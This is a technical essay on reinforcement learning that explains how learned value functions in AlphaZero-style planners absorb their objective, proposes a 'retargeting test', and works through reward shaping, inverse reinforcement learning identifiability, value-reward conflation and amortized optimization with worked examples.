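# Amortized value functions and the entanglement of objectives with planning

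## Objectives, value functions, search and the retargeting test

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives rewards, and adjusts itself so as to collect more of them. Many of the programs it has produced also plan: before choosing an action they compute what the various actions would lead to, a computation that goes by the name of look-ahead. Chess programs are the standard example. A strong one follows lines of play many moves deep and beats every human player, and its learned parts come from training on a single objective, which is winning. (An objective is whatever decides a system's score, such as a win condition or a reward function.)

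Suppose that someone now changes the program's objective to selfmate, in which White must force an unwilling Black to give checkmate, and leaves the rest of the program alone. The pieces move as before, so the ability to work out what follows from a move should be just as useful. Yet the program may be useless at the new task. Reversing the sign of its evaluations, so that good positions count as bad ones, would not fix this. The program would throw its pieces away, but White cannot force Black to do anything with a bare king, and selfmates generally require a lot of precisely placed material.

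One possible explanation is that the program stores its objective in two places. The first is a rule for scoring finished games, which a programmer can rewrite in a minute. The second is a learned estimate of how unfinished games are going, which took millions of games to train and is specific to the goal of winning.

### States, rewards and values

Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, builds the standard formal model, the Markov decision process, from five ingredients:

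- states $s$, which in chess are board positions;
- actions $a$, the legal moves;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ (in chess always 0 or 1, since a move has exactly one result);
- a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for each such step;
- a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for every step that it lies in the future.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Plaat points out that chess is not quite Markov, because the rules on repeated positions and on fifty moves without progress depend on earlier moves. Programs handle this by including the relevant history in the state.

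A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. Its value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward to expect from state $s$ when the policy makes all the choices. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the undiscounted case as

$$V^\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t,a_t)\right),$$

where the expectation runs over everything that chance and the policy might do. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity for someone who takes action $a$ first and follows the policy after that.

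The value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it, and the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, expresses that dependence:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\bigr).$$

This describes how well a given policy does. To describe the best that any policy could do, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, replace the average over the policy's actions with a maximum, which gives the Bellman optimality equation:

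$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\bigr).$$

The best achievable value of a state comes from the action with the highest average sum of immediate reward and discounted best value of the next state. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the sum on the right side of the equation for a single action $a$, before taking the maximum. Anyone who had $Q^*$ could play perfectly without look-ahead by picking the action with the highest $Q^*$ value in each state.

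For chess the equation becomes very simple. There is no discount ($\gamma = 1$), and the reward is zero until the game ends, when it is $+1$ for a win, $0$ for a draw and $-1$ for a loss. If every position's value is from the point of view of the player to move, then

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \bigl(-V^*(s')\bigr),$$

with the official result as the value of a finished game. The minus sign is there because the other player moves next and has the opposite interest. If a computer could apply this equation all the way down to the finished games, changing the objective would be trivial: rewrite the results at the bottom and run the calculation again. No computer can do that for chess. Programs stop looking at some depth and put an estimate, the evaluation, in place of the true value. Plaat traces this pairing of search and evaluation to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing.

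### How AlphaZero chooses a move

In AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, the evaluation is entirely learned. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$ that takes in a position and puts out two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s).$$

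The vector $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each move, as a first guess at which moves are worth considering. The number $v$, between $-1$ and $+1$, estimates the final result.

Monte Carlo tree search then builds a tree of positions one simulation at a time, starting from the current board position. *AlphaViT* (2024) divides the search into four steps: select, expand and evaluate, back up, and play.

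Selection walks down the tree from the root. At each position it takes the move that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + C(s)\,\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}\,\sqrt{N(s)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is a running average of the evaluations found so far behind that move (an estimate, then, and not the exact $Q^*$ above). $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for the move, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has already tried it, and $N(s)$ counts its visits to the position as a whole. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has neglected. It shrinks as visits accumulate, so that, as *Chess AI* (2021) explains, the sampled values count for more and more. The factor $C(s)$ sets the size of the bonus:

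$$C(s) = \log\frac{1+N(s)+c_{\text{base}}}{c_{\text{base}}} + c_{\text{init}}.$$

The exploration coefficient hardly varies in practice. With the constants in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020), 19,652 and 2.5, it rises from 2.50 to 2.54 over 800 simulations.

A made-up example shows how strongly $\mathbf{p}$ affects the search under this rule. Suppose a position has 100 visits. The favourite move has probability 0.5, 60 visits and an average value of 0.10, so its score is about $0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30$. An untried move with probability 0.001 has a bonus of 0.025, which is its whole score if its average value starts at zero. If the favourite keeps its average value and receives nearly all the later visits, the search will make more than 2,000 further visits before it first tries the other move.

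When the walk arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree, the search adds it, runs the network on it once, and stores the new move probabilities. The value $v$ then travels back up the path to the root. Every move on the path gains one visit and has its average updated, with the sign alternating between the players. Silver and colleagues contrast this averaging with the older alpha-beta method, which passes up the single best line under perfect play by both sides and, with it, the largest errors of the evaluation. Averaging over a big subtree tends to cancel such errors out. (It cancels scattered errors. An evaluation that is wrong in the same direction everywhere stays wrong after averaging.)

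After the last simulation the program turns the visit counts at the root into move probabilities,

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}},$$

where a low "temperature" $\tau$ concentrates the probability on the most visited move. In match play it simply makes that move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, their 2018 article in *Science*, follow one such search through a million simulations, in a game against the champion program Stockfish. AlphaZero considers advancing a pawn to c6 and in the end advances a different one, to d5. So the search does real work, and can overrule the network's first guess.

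### Training on results and visit counts

The network starts with random weights, and the program plays against itself. Each finished game yields a result $z$ of $-1$, $0$ or $+1$, and each position in it yields the search's probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term pulls $v$ towards the game's actual result, the second pulls $\mathbf{p}$ towards the search's move probabilities, and the third keeps the weights small. For chess, training ran for 700,000 steps and 44 million games, with 800 simulations per move.

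The training loop improves the network because the search plays better than the network alone. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that visits concentrate on the moves with the largest action values, so a network that imitates the visit counts shifts towards those moves, and the next search starts from a better guess. In effect, training stores the results of much past look-ahead in the weights, which makes it a case of amortized optimization.

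Training makes both outputs depend on the objective. The value $v$ is fitted directly to $z$. The move probabilities depend on $z$ indirectly, because they are trained to match visit counts, which depend on $Q$, the averages of values fitted to $z$. Strictly, $v$ estimates the result of a game between two players who both play as AlphaZero does and try to win.

### Where the rules of the game enter

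AlphaZero has perfect knowledge of the rules, and Silver and colleagues list all the ways it uses them. During the search, the rules supply the legal moves and the positions they lead to, and determine when a game is over and how to score it. The rules also shape the format of the network's inputs and outputs, and the typical number of legal moves sets how much random noise the program adds at the root to encourage exploration. Training also cuts off overlong games. The network provides everything else that guides the search.

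The search uses the game's rules to list legal moves and to score finished games. Only the scoring depends on the objective, because the legal moves are the same for a player who wants to lose. The scoring rule applies only when a simulation reaches the end of a game, which practically none of 800 simulations will do from an opening position, and every other number in the averages is a value estimate $v$.

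The match against Stockfish gives an idea of how much the network contributes. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, but AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. Silver and colleagues suggest that the network made up for the difference by concentrating the search on the most promising lines, meaning those most promising for a player who wants to win.

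If a programmer reverses the scoring rule and changes nothing else, simulations that reach checkmate return the new score, but those that stop earlier return the old value estimate. The search averages these scores and estimates, and the old move probabilities still determine which lines are simulated at all. Near the end of a game, the new objective may determine the program's moves, but earlier in the game the program still plays to win.

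### The retargeting test

This suggests a general experiment, the retargeting test: change the objective, leave all trained parts as they are, and see whether the system plans well for the new objective. If it does, the objective was a separate component. If it fails because other learned parts would have to change along with the objective, then the system is entangled. (Whether passing the test for many goals amounts to general-purpose search, a process that can plan for any goal from a wide class, is a further matter.)

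The retargeting test keeps the environment fixed and changes only what counts as success. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) deals with the opposite case, in which the environment changes after training. Most new chess rules also change the environment, because they alter how pieces move. One exception is among the nine chess variants that Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues studied in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020). In that variant, forcing stalemate counts as a win instead of a draw, which changes the score of some finished games but leaves every legal move the same. However, Tomašev and colleagues trained a new network from scratch for each variant, because they wanted to see what near-optimal play would look like, so their results are not a retargeting test. A network trained this way could still serve as a benchmark for one,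 since it shows what good planning looks like under the new objective.

An experimenter can put the new objective in three places, the simplest of which is the system's input. Murphy's general picture of an agent includes a policy that receives a goal along with the state. AlphaZero has no goal input. Its chess input consists of 119 grids that record pieces, castling rights, repetitions and the like, and none of them specifies the win condition. A system that does have a goal input may still not respond to it properly. The robot models in *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) receive their target's location through the camera image, and they learned from demonstrations with stationary targets. If the target moves after the arm has started moving, the combination of arm position and target may lie far outside those demonstrations, and the model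 can fail to react.

The objective can also go into the search's scoring rule. In AlphaZero that reaches only finished games, but some planners use the scoring rule for every plan they consider. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) works with a world model, a learned component that predicts what follows from an action, and scores a sequence of actions $A$ by

$$J(A) = \lVert \hat{z}_H(A) - E(g) \rVert^2,$$

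the squared distance between the predicted encoding of the situation after the last action and the encoding of a picture of the goal, $g$. A new picture makes a new objective, with no retraining. Failure under such a rule still needs careful reading. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) contains a proof that scoring by distance to the goal can leave a planner stuck even when its predictions are perfect, and on the tasks tested there, a nearer target let the same frozen models reach goals that they otherwise missed. Those models already had what they needed, and the distance to the final goal was a poor guide.

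The third place is inside the network. The alignment researcher John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes finding the system's internal concept for what its developers want, finding its internal search process, and rewiring the search to aim at that concept. Wentworth says the proposal assumes that the network contains a retargetable search process, and grants that this assumption could fail. A commenter on the post thinks it usually will, and gives the chess engine Stockfish as an example. Its search could in principle aim at anything, such as having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. But the heuristics that make the search fast are specialised for judging whether a move is likely to win, and would be no use for collecting pawns. The commenter thinks finding equally good heuristics for the new aim would probably take an entirely parallel learning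 process.

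## How a value function absorbs its objective

The optimal value function $V^*$ depends on the reward, the dynamics (the transition probabilities), and the assumption that every future choice will be the best one, including the opponent's in chess. It combines these into one number per state, and that number alone is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

A corridor makes a good example. It has eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, and a walker moves one cell left or right at each step (at cell 0, a step left leaves the walker in place). Entering cell 10 pays 1 and ends the episode. No other step pays anything, and the discount is 0.9. The best policy is to keep walking right, and since the payment shrinks by a factor of 0.9 for every step that comes before it,

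$$V^*(s) = 0.9^{\,9-s} \quad \text{for cells 0 to 9.}$$

The table compares these values with those for two variations. On the slippery floor, each step fails half the time, leaving the walker in place. The random walker's steps always succeed, but it chooses left or right with equal probability. The reward is the same in all three columns.

| Cell | Best policy | Best policy, slippery floor | Random walker |
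|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.387 | 0.149 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.430 | 0.183 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.478 | 0.223 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.531 | 0.273 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.333 | 0.068 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.407 | 0.108 |
| 6 | 0.729 | 0.498 | 0.172 |
| 7 | 0.810 | 0.609 | 0.274 |
| 8 | 0.900 | 0.744 | 0.437 |
| 9 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.696 |

Someone who saw only cell 0's value of 0.149 could not tell whether the floor was slippery or the prize was small, because a prize of about 0.39 on a floor that isn't slippery gives the same value.

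The table has no separate entry for the goal and represents its location only through the rise in values from cell 0 to cell 9. Cell 9 has the highest value because it is one step before the prize, while cell 10 itself has value 0 because nothing more can happen there. If the prize moved to cell 0, every entry except that of cell 5 would be wrong, and a search that used those entries to evaluate the cells where it stopped would have the same errors.

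### Getting the reward back out

The objective is still in these numbers, and a little algebra extracts it. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from $Q^*$ leaves the reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\bigr].$$

For the step right from cell 5, $Q^*$ is 0.6561 and the best value at cell 6 is 0.729, which gives $0.6561 - 0.9 \times 0.729 = 0$. For the step left from cell 5, $Q^*$ is 0.5314, and $0.5314 - 0.9 \times 0.5905$ is again 0. The step right from cell 9 gives $1 - 0.9 \times 0 = 1$. This is the only one of the twenty combinations of cell and action with a nonzero result, so the calculation identifies the step that earns the prize.

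The formula returns the average reward of an action. When an action has several possible outcomes, a designer could raise the reward for one and lower it for another without changing $Q^*$, provided the average stays the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call this $S'$-redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

The subtraction needs a model of the dynamics because it uses the value of the next state. Suppose an analyst has the correct $Q^*$ for good footing but believes the floor is slippery, so that a step right from cell 5 reaches cell 6 half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in cell 5. The analyst then recovers a reward of 0.033 for that step instead of 0, and 0.55 for the step into cell 10 instead of 1. The analyst couldn't detect the mistake from these numbers, because on a slippery floor those rewards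 would produce exactly this $Q^*$.

Less comes back from $V^*$ than from $Q^*$. Without a model, $V^*$ gives a ranking of states and no way to tell which action leads to the better ones. With a model, it gives the reward of the best action in each state, but only a ceiling for the others: a step left from cell 5 could pay anything up to 0.125 and $V^*$ would be the same. The gap closes if the reward depends on the state alone. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains a proof that, for given dynamics and a given policy, value functions and state-only rewards correspond one to one, through

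$$R = (I - \gamma T^\pi)\,V^\pi,$$

where $T^\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy and $I$ is the identity matrix.

All of this assumed exact values, but learned values contain errors. Recovering a small reward by subtracting two large, nearly equal values makes those errors large relative to the result. If each entry of $Q$ is off by up to $\varepsilon$, the recovered reward can be off by $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$. At cell 0, the true $Q^*$ is 0.387 for a step right and 0.349 for a step left into the wall. Errors of only 0.02 in opposite directions reverse that order. The recovered reward then includes 0.037 for every step into the wall, and the best policy at cell 0 is to keep stepping into it.

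Chess has a sparser reward still. With no discount and no payment before the end, the recovered reward of a move is simply the change in evaluation that it brings about, which for best play should be zero. If evaluations are off by up to 0.05, a game of eighty moves can yield eighty spurious rewards of up to 0.1 each, and one real reward of 1 at the end. (With their signs, most of these errors cancel over the whole game. That is little comfort to somebody who inspects the moves one by one to find out which of them pays.)

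### Adding a value function to the reward

Reward shaping deliberately mixes reward and value. A learner in the corridor gets no feedback until it first stumbles into cell 10, so designers often add extra reward for progress, which can backfire. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated cyclist received a bonus for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it, and learned to ride in circles near the starting point.

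Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that such payments must take to be safe. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add to each step's reward

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over $n$ steps, the discounted additions sum to $\gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. The states in between drop out because the amount added on arriving at each one is subtracted on leaving it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) notes that no cycle through the states brings a net benefit, so an agent cannot gain by circling as the cyclist did.

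The proof is short. Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the Bellman equation for $Q^*$, add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the expectation, and the result is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with the solution

$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive constant, may lead to bad policies unless the designer assumes more about the environment. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the potential must be zero in terminal states, where no later step can cancel the bonus.

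The most informative potential is $V^*$ itself. The shaped reward is then $r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, which on average equals the advantage, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for every worse one. In the corridor, a step left from cell 5 has a shaped reward of $-0.125$, and every step right has a shaped reward of 0, including the step into cell 10, where $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. Reaching the prize no longer gives a positive reward, but a walker who considers only the next reward still goes straight to it.

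One-step choice is optimal here because $V^*$ already contains the result of all the planning, but a learner does not automatically benefit from this. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an ordinary algorithm with the shaped reward and the original discount still estimates long-term consequences, and they propose lowering the discount along with changing the reward. In Müller and Kudenko's example of this wasted effort, on a 25-by-25 grid with $V^*$ as the potential, learners whose $Q$ estimates all started at 1 or all at $-1$ had not converged after 100,000 training steps.

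One-step choice can work even when the values are inaccurate. In a chain of ten states, Cheng and colleagues compared two stand-ins for $V^*$: the values of a random policy and those of a short-sighted policy. The random policy earned less from the starting state, but its values rose in the same direction as $V^*$ and led to the best policy with a much shortened horizon, whereas the short-sighted policy's values did not. Similarly, the values in the last column of the corridor table are far too low, but they increase all the way to cell 9, so a walker who always steps to the neighboring cell with the higher value reaches the prize. A one-step chooser needs only the order of the values, which is specific to the objective.

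### Rewards that stay valid when the dynamics change

The shaping theorem poses a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring an objective from behaviour. If the reward and its shaped versions all lead to the same best policy, an observer cannot tell them apart by watching that policy.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what is missing. They consider an agent that picks better actions more often but gives every action some probability, with a parameter $\lambda$ that sets how random it is. For an observed policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ of the state whatsoever, the reward

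$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

makes $\pi$ optimal and has $v$ as its value function. Counting unknowns shows why. The corridor has ten cells with two actions each, which makes twenty rewards to find. The policy supplies only ten independent numbers, because the two probabilities in each cell sum to 1. The ten missing numbers are the value table. More observations of the same kind do not help, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the limit for rewards on states and actions however rich the data. For steps that the agent never takes, there is even more freedom: *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds arbitrary changes to their rewards to the list of what behaviour cannot reveal.

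This ambiguity matters only when the dynamics change, because until then all the candidate rewards have the same optimal actions. For example, suppose the shaped corridor reward is stored as a number for each button in each cell, with 0 for "right" and a negative number for "left". If the buttons are then rewired so that "right" moves the walker left, an agent that optimises the stored reward keeps pressing "right", ends up against the wall at cell 0 and stays there. With the original reward, which is 1 for entering cell 10, planning again would find the goal at once.

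In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) call a learned reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every one of them. They call the advantage a "heavily entangled" reward because it scores each action by what the best policy would do in the training environment. They prove that a reward disentangled for all dynamics can depend only on the state. Conversely, they show that if the true reward depends only on the state and the environment meets a condition on how its states connect, then a learned state-only reward that explains the behaviour is disentangled.

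Their method trains a function in two parts,

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

so that $h$ can take up the shaping and leave $g$ clean. In a deterministic environment with a state-only true reward, the ideal result is $g = r$ and $h = V^*$, each up to a constant. Training then separates the objective from the values that contain it.

The experiments test this by learning a reward in one environment and training a new policy on it in another. In a small maze, the wall moved from one side to the other between training and test. Only the state-only version of the method, whose reward depended on the state and not the action, reached the target consistently. Versions whose reward also depended on the action had learned to reward the old path, which was now blocked. In a harder task, a simulated four-legged "ant" lost the use of two front legs. A policy trained on the state-only reward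 learned a new crawling gait and scored 130, while a policy copied from the demonstrations scored $-59$. Training on the true reward scored 316, so the state-only reward helped but fell well short of the true one.

Cao and colleagues later corrected the theory by giving a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Fu and colleagues had not stated precisely what the available actions must be like, and on some readings their condition is too weak. For example, the states can be connected in the required way in an environment with only one action, but an observer still learns nothing from the agent's behaviour because the agent has no choices to make.

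Observing behavior in a second environment can also identify the reward, even when the reward depends on more than the state. Two agents with the same reward but different dynamics or discounts must have different value functions, and if the two settings differ enough, only one reward (up to a constant) explains both policies. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for this, including when only the discount differs. Cao and colleagues note that the reward is found by solving a system of linear equations, so if the two settings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also studies how errors in the policy estimate affect the reward. In a game, the outcome of a player's actions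 also depends on the opponent, and *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) describes cases in which one fixed pair of policies cannot identify the exact reward.

In the newest work on which environments to choose, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first cycle through all the available dynamics and then request demonstrations wherever the reward is still most uncertain in ways that matter for transfer. In their experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. Their guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, but nobody has a list of such features for the objective inside a large network. The guarantees also assume that the demonstrator's degree of randomness is known, though the paper bounds the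 extra error when the demonstrator is not quite optimal.

### When values pass for rewards

A chess player protects the queen because doing so helps to win the game. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes from Stanford, uses this example to distinguish means from ends. Keeping the queen safe has value but earns no reward. The rules of chess make this distinction clear, but value and reward are easy to confuse when a program has to learn its reward from people.

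Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, define the confusion precisely. A stand-in reward $\hat r$ conflates reward and value to degree $\beta$, with $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1, if up to shift and scale

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*.$$

Here $V_*$ is a version of the optimal value function for tasks that never end, and measures how much better things will go from a given state than they do on average.

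The example has three states. In the *common state* the reward is 0, and an attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$. If it succeeds, the agent reaches the *instrumental goal*, where the reward is $-1$ per step and the agent can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the *terminal goal*, where it receives a large reward $M$ and returns to the common state. The best policy always moves on, while the worst stays at the instrumental goal forever and averages $-1$ per step.

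With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the best policy averages 0.97 per step because it spends 98% of its time waiting in the common state. Relative to the common state, the terminal goal has a value of about 99 and the instrumental goal about 97, although their rewards are 100 and $-1$. With $\beta = 0.05$, an agent that stays at the instrumental goal collects a stand-in reward of 3.9 at every step, while moving on would average only about 1.0 in stand-in reward. The agent therefore stays, and its true average reward is $-1$, the worst possible. For these values of $M$ and $\epsilon$, any $\beta$ above about 0.02 has the same effect. More generally, Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however slight, a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\epsilon$ make the optimal policy for $\hat r$ the worst one for $r$.

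This is consistent with the shaping theorem, which allows a designer to add $V^*$ safely as a potential. A potential rewards a change in value, whereas conflation rewards the value itself. Suppose that entering a cell in the corridor gives a reward equal to that cell's value. A walker who shuttles between cells 8 and 9 forever collects about 9.5 after discounting, and has no reason to enter cell 10, where the rewards stop. With $V^*$ as a potential, the shaping reward is $-0.19$ for each step from 9 back to 8 and zero for the return step.

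Conflation can arise from a standard way of learning rewards, in which people choose between short clips of behaviour and a program fits a reward to their choices. The program fits the reward as if people judged each clip only by the total reward within it. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider how promising the clip's final state is. If each comparison is between single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the fitted reward with unlimited data is the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value.

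Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must use a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ibarz and others in which an agent with a reward learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Finishing the level ends the game and its rewards, while the top rung is always available. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that learned rewards in real settings will rarely be an exact mixture of $r$ and $V_*$. As a remedy, Van Roy describes fitting a reward and a value function to the choices at the same time, with the value function accounting for how promising each clip's ending looks.

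## Amortized optimization and the amortization gap

The corridor's values fit in a table with ten rows. Chess has far too many positions for a table, so a chess program uses one function trained to output an approximate value, or a promising move, for any position. Researchers call this amortized optimization. To amortize a cost is to spread it out, and here the program spreads the computation from one long training run over every later use of the function.

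Take a family of problems, one for each context $c$, where the task is to find the answer $x$ with the lowest cost $f(x;c)$. Direct optimization solves each problem when it arrives:

$$x^*(c) = \arg\min_x f(x;c).$$

Amortized optimization instead adjusts the weights $\theta$ of a single function so that its answers have a low cost on average,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_c\bigl[f(\hat{x}_\theta(c);c)\bigr],$$

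and then answers a new problem by evaluating $\hat{x}_\theta$ once. The amortization gap for a given problem is the extra cost of that answer, $f(\hat{x}_\theta(c);c) - f(x^*(c);c)$.

For example, suppose $c$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the quantity to minimize is $(x-c^2)^2$. A direct optimizer finds $x = c^2$ each time, which reduces it to zero. If the trained function has to be a straight line, the best choice is $\hat{x}(c) = c - \tfrac{1}{6}$, and its amortization gap averages 1/180, or about 0.006.

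*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes two ways to train such a function. One scores its answers with $f$, as in the formula above. The other fits it to answers that a slower solver has already found, which is how AlphaZero uses its search to train its move probabilities. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network takes 0.4 milliseconds to solve a batch of 1,024 problems, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

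Amos also distinguishes fully amortized models, which never use $f$ after training, from semi-amortized models, which still do. A semi-amortized model can, for instance, start from a learned first guess and improve it with a few steps of gradient descent on $f$.

### Measuring the gap

The term "amortized" comes from statistical inference. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) used "amortized inference" for algorithms that do computation upfront so that later queries are fast. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) applied the idea to psychology and argued that people reuse earlier inferences when they answer related questions.

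The best measurements of the gap come from variational autoencoders, which model each picture $y$ as generated from hidden variables. Computing the exact distribution of those variables for a given picture takes too much computation, so the method approximates it with a distribution $q$ from a simple family. The score $\mathcal{L}[q]$ measures the quality of $q$ and never exceeds $\log p(y)$, the log of the probability that the model gives to the picture. A direct optimizer would search for the best member of the family, $q^*$, separately for every picture. An autoencoder amortizes this search with an encoder, a network that outputs some $q$ for any picture in one pass.

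Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the total error accordingly:

$$\log p(y) - \mathcal{L}[q] = \underbrace{\log p(y) - \mathcal{L}[q^*]}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[q]}_{\text{amortization gap}}.$$

The approximation gap remains even with the best member of the family, because the family is too simple. The amortization gap is the encoder's fault. To measure it, Cremer and colleagues took trained models and optimized $q$ from scratch for each of up to 1,000 training pictures. With a simple family of Gaussian distributions they found these averages, in nats (one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability):

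| Pictures | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Items of clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified colour photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The amortization gap grows faster than the approximation gap as images get harder to model. A more flexible family of distributions cut the approximation gap for photographs to 1.60 nats but left an amortization gap of 42.12 nats, so most of the error came from the encoder. A bigger encoder reduced the amortization gap for images of clothing from 4.22 to 3.09 nats, but bigger encoders also overfitted and did worse on images outside the training set.

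### Policies as amortized planners

In planning, the context is the state and the answer is an action. Amos writes the objective to minimize as $f(a;s) = -Q(s,a)$, so the best action is the one with the highest action-value. A policy network is then an amortized optimizer, because it has learned to output good actions without comparing the alternatives.

Here the objective is part of $f$, not the context, because $Q$ depends on the reward. It affects the policy's weights only through training. After training, a fully amortized policy receives only a state, so nobody can change the objective by changing the input. Amos finds it remarkable that such models so often predict good solutions without using the objective again.

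Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, measured the gap for policies that control simulated robots. They took the action distribution that a policy network produced in each of 100 random states, and improved it by gradient ascent on the learned $Q$ to see how much better it could get. The gaps were small, with a negligible effect on the trained robots' performance. (They mattered more during training, when a poor estimate keeps the robot from exploring promising actions.)

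Marino and colleagues also built a semi-amortized policy. It starts with some parameters $\lambda$ for the action distribution and repeatedly updates them,

$$\lambda \leftarrow h_\phi(s, \lambda, \nabla_\lambda J),$$

where $h_\phi$ is a trained network and $J$ is the score that the distribution earns, made up of $Q$ and a bonus for randomness. Five updates per action were enough to match or beat an ordinary policy network on every task. More important here, the gradient $\nabla_\lambda J$ brings information about the objective in while the policy is choosing. Marino and colleagues argue that an ordinary policy network cannot generalise to a new objective, whereas theirs may be able to.

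They tested this on a simulated runner called HalfCheetah. They trained the updating network with one kind of value estimate, learned directly from experience, and then gave it another kind, which used a learned model of the runner's dynamics. Without further training, it performed as well as an agent trained with the second kind from the start. This is encouraging, but it is an easier task than the retargeting test because both estimates were for the same reward. To make the runner do something else, an experimenter would need a $Q$ for the new reward, and the existing $Q$ is a learned function that contains the old reward. AlphaZero's search has the same limitation, since it relies mostly on the learned value $v$.

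### Strength with and without search

Board games show much larger gaps than the simulated robots. The usual measure is the Elo rating, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of the time. The difference between a network's ratings with and without search is a rough estimate of its amortization gap. This difference probably understates the distance to perfect play, since the search is also imperfect.

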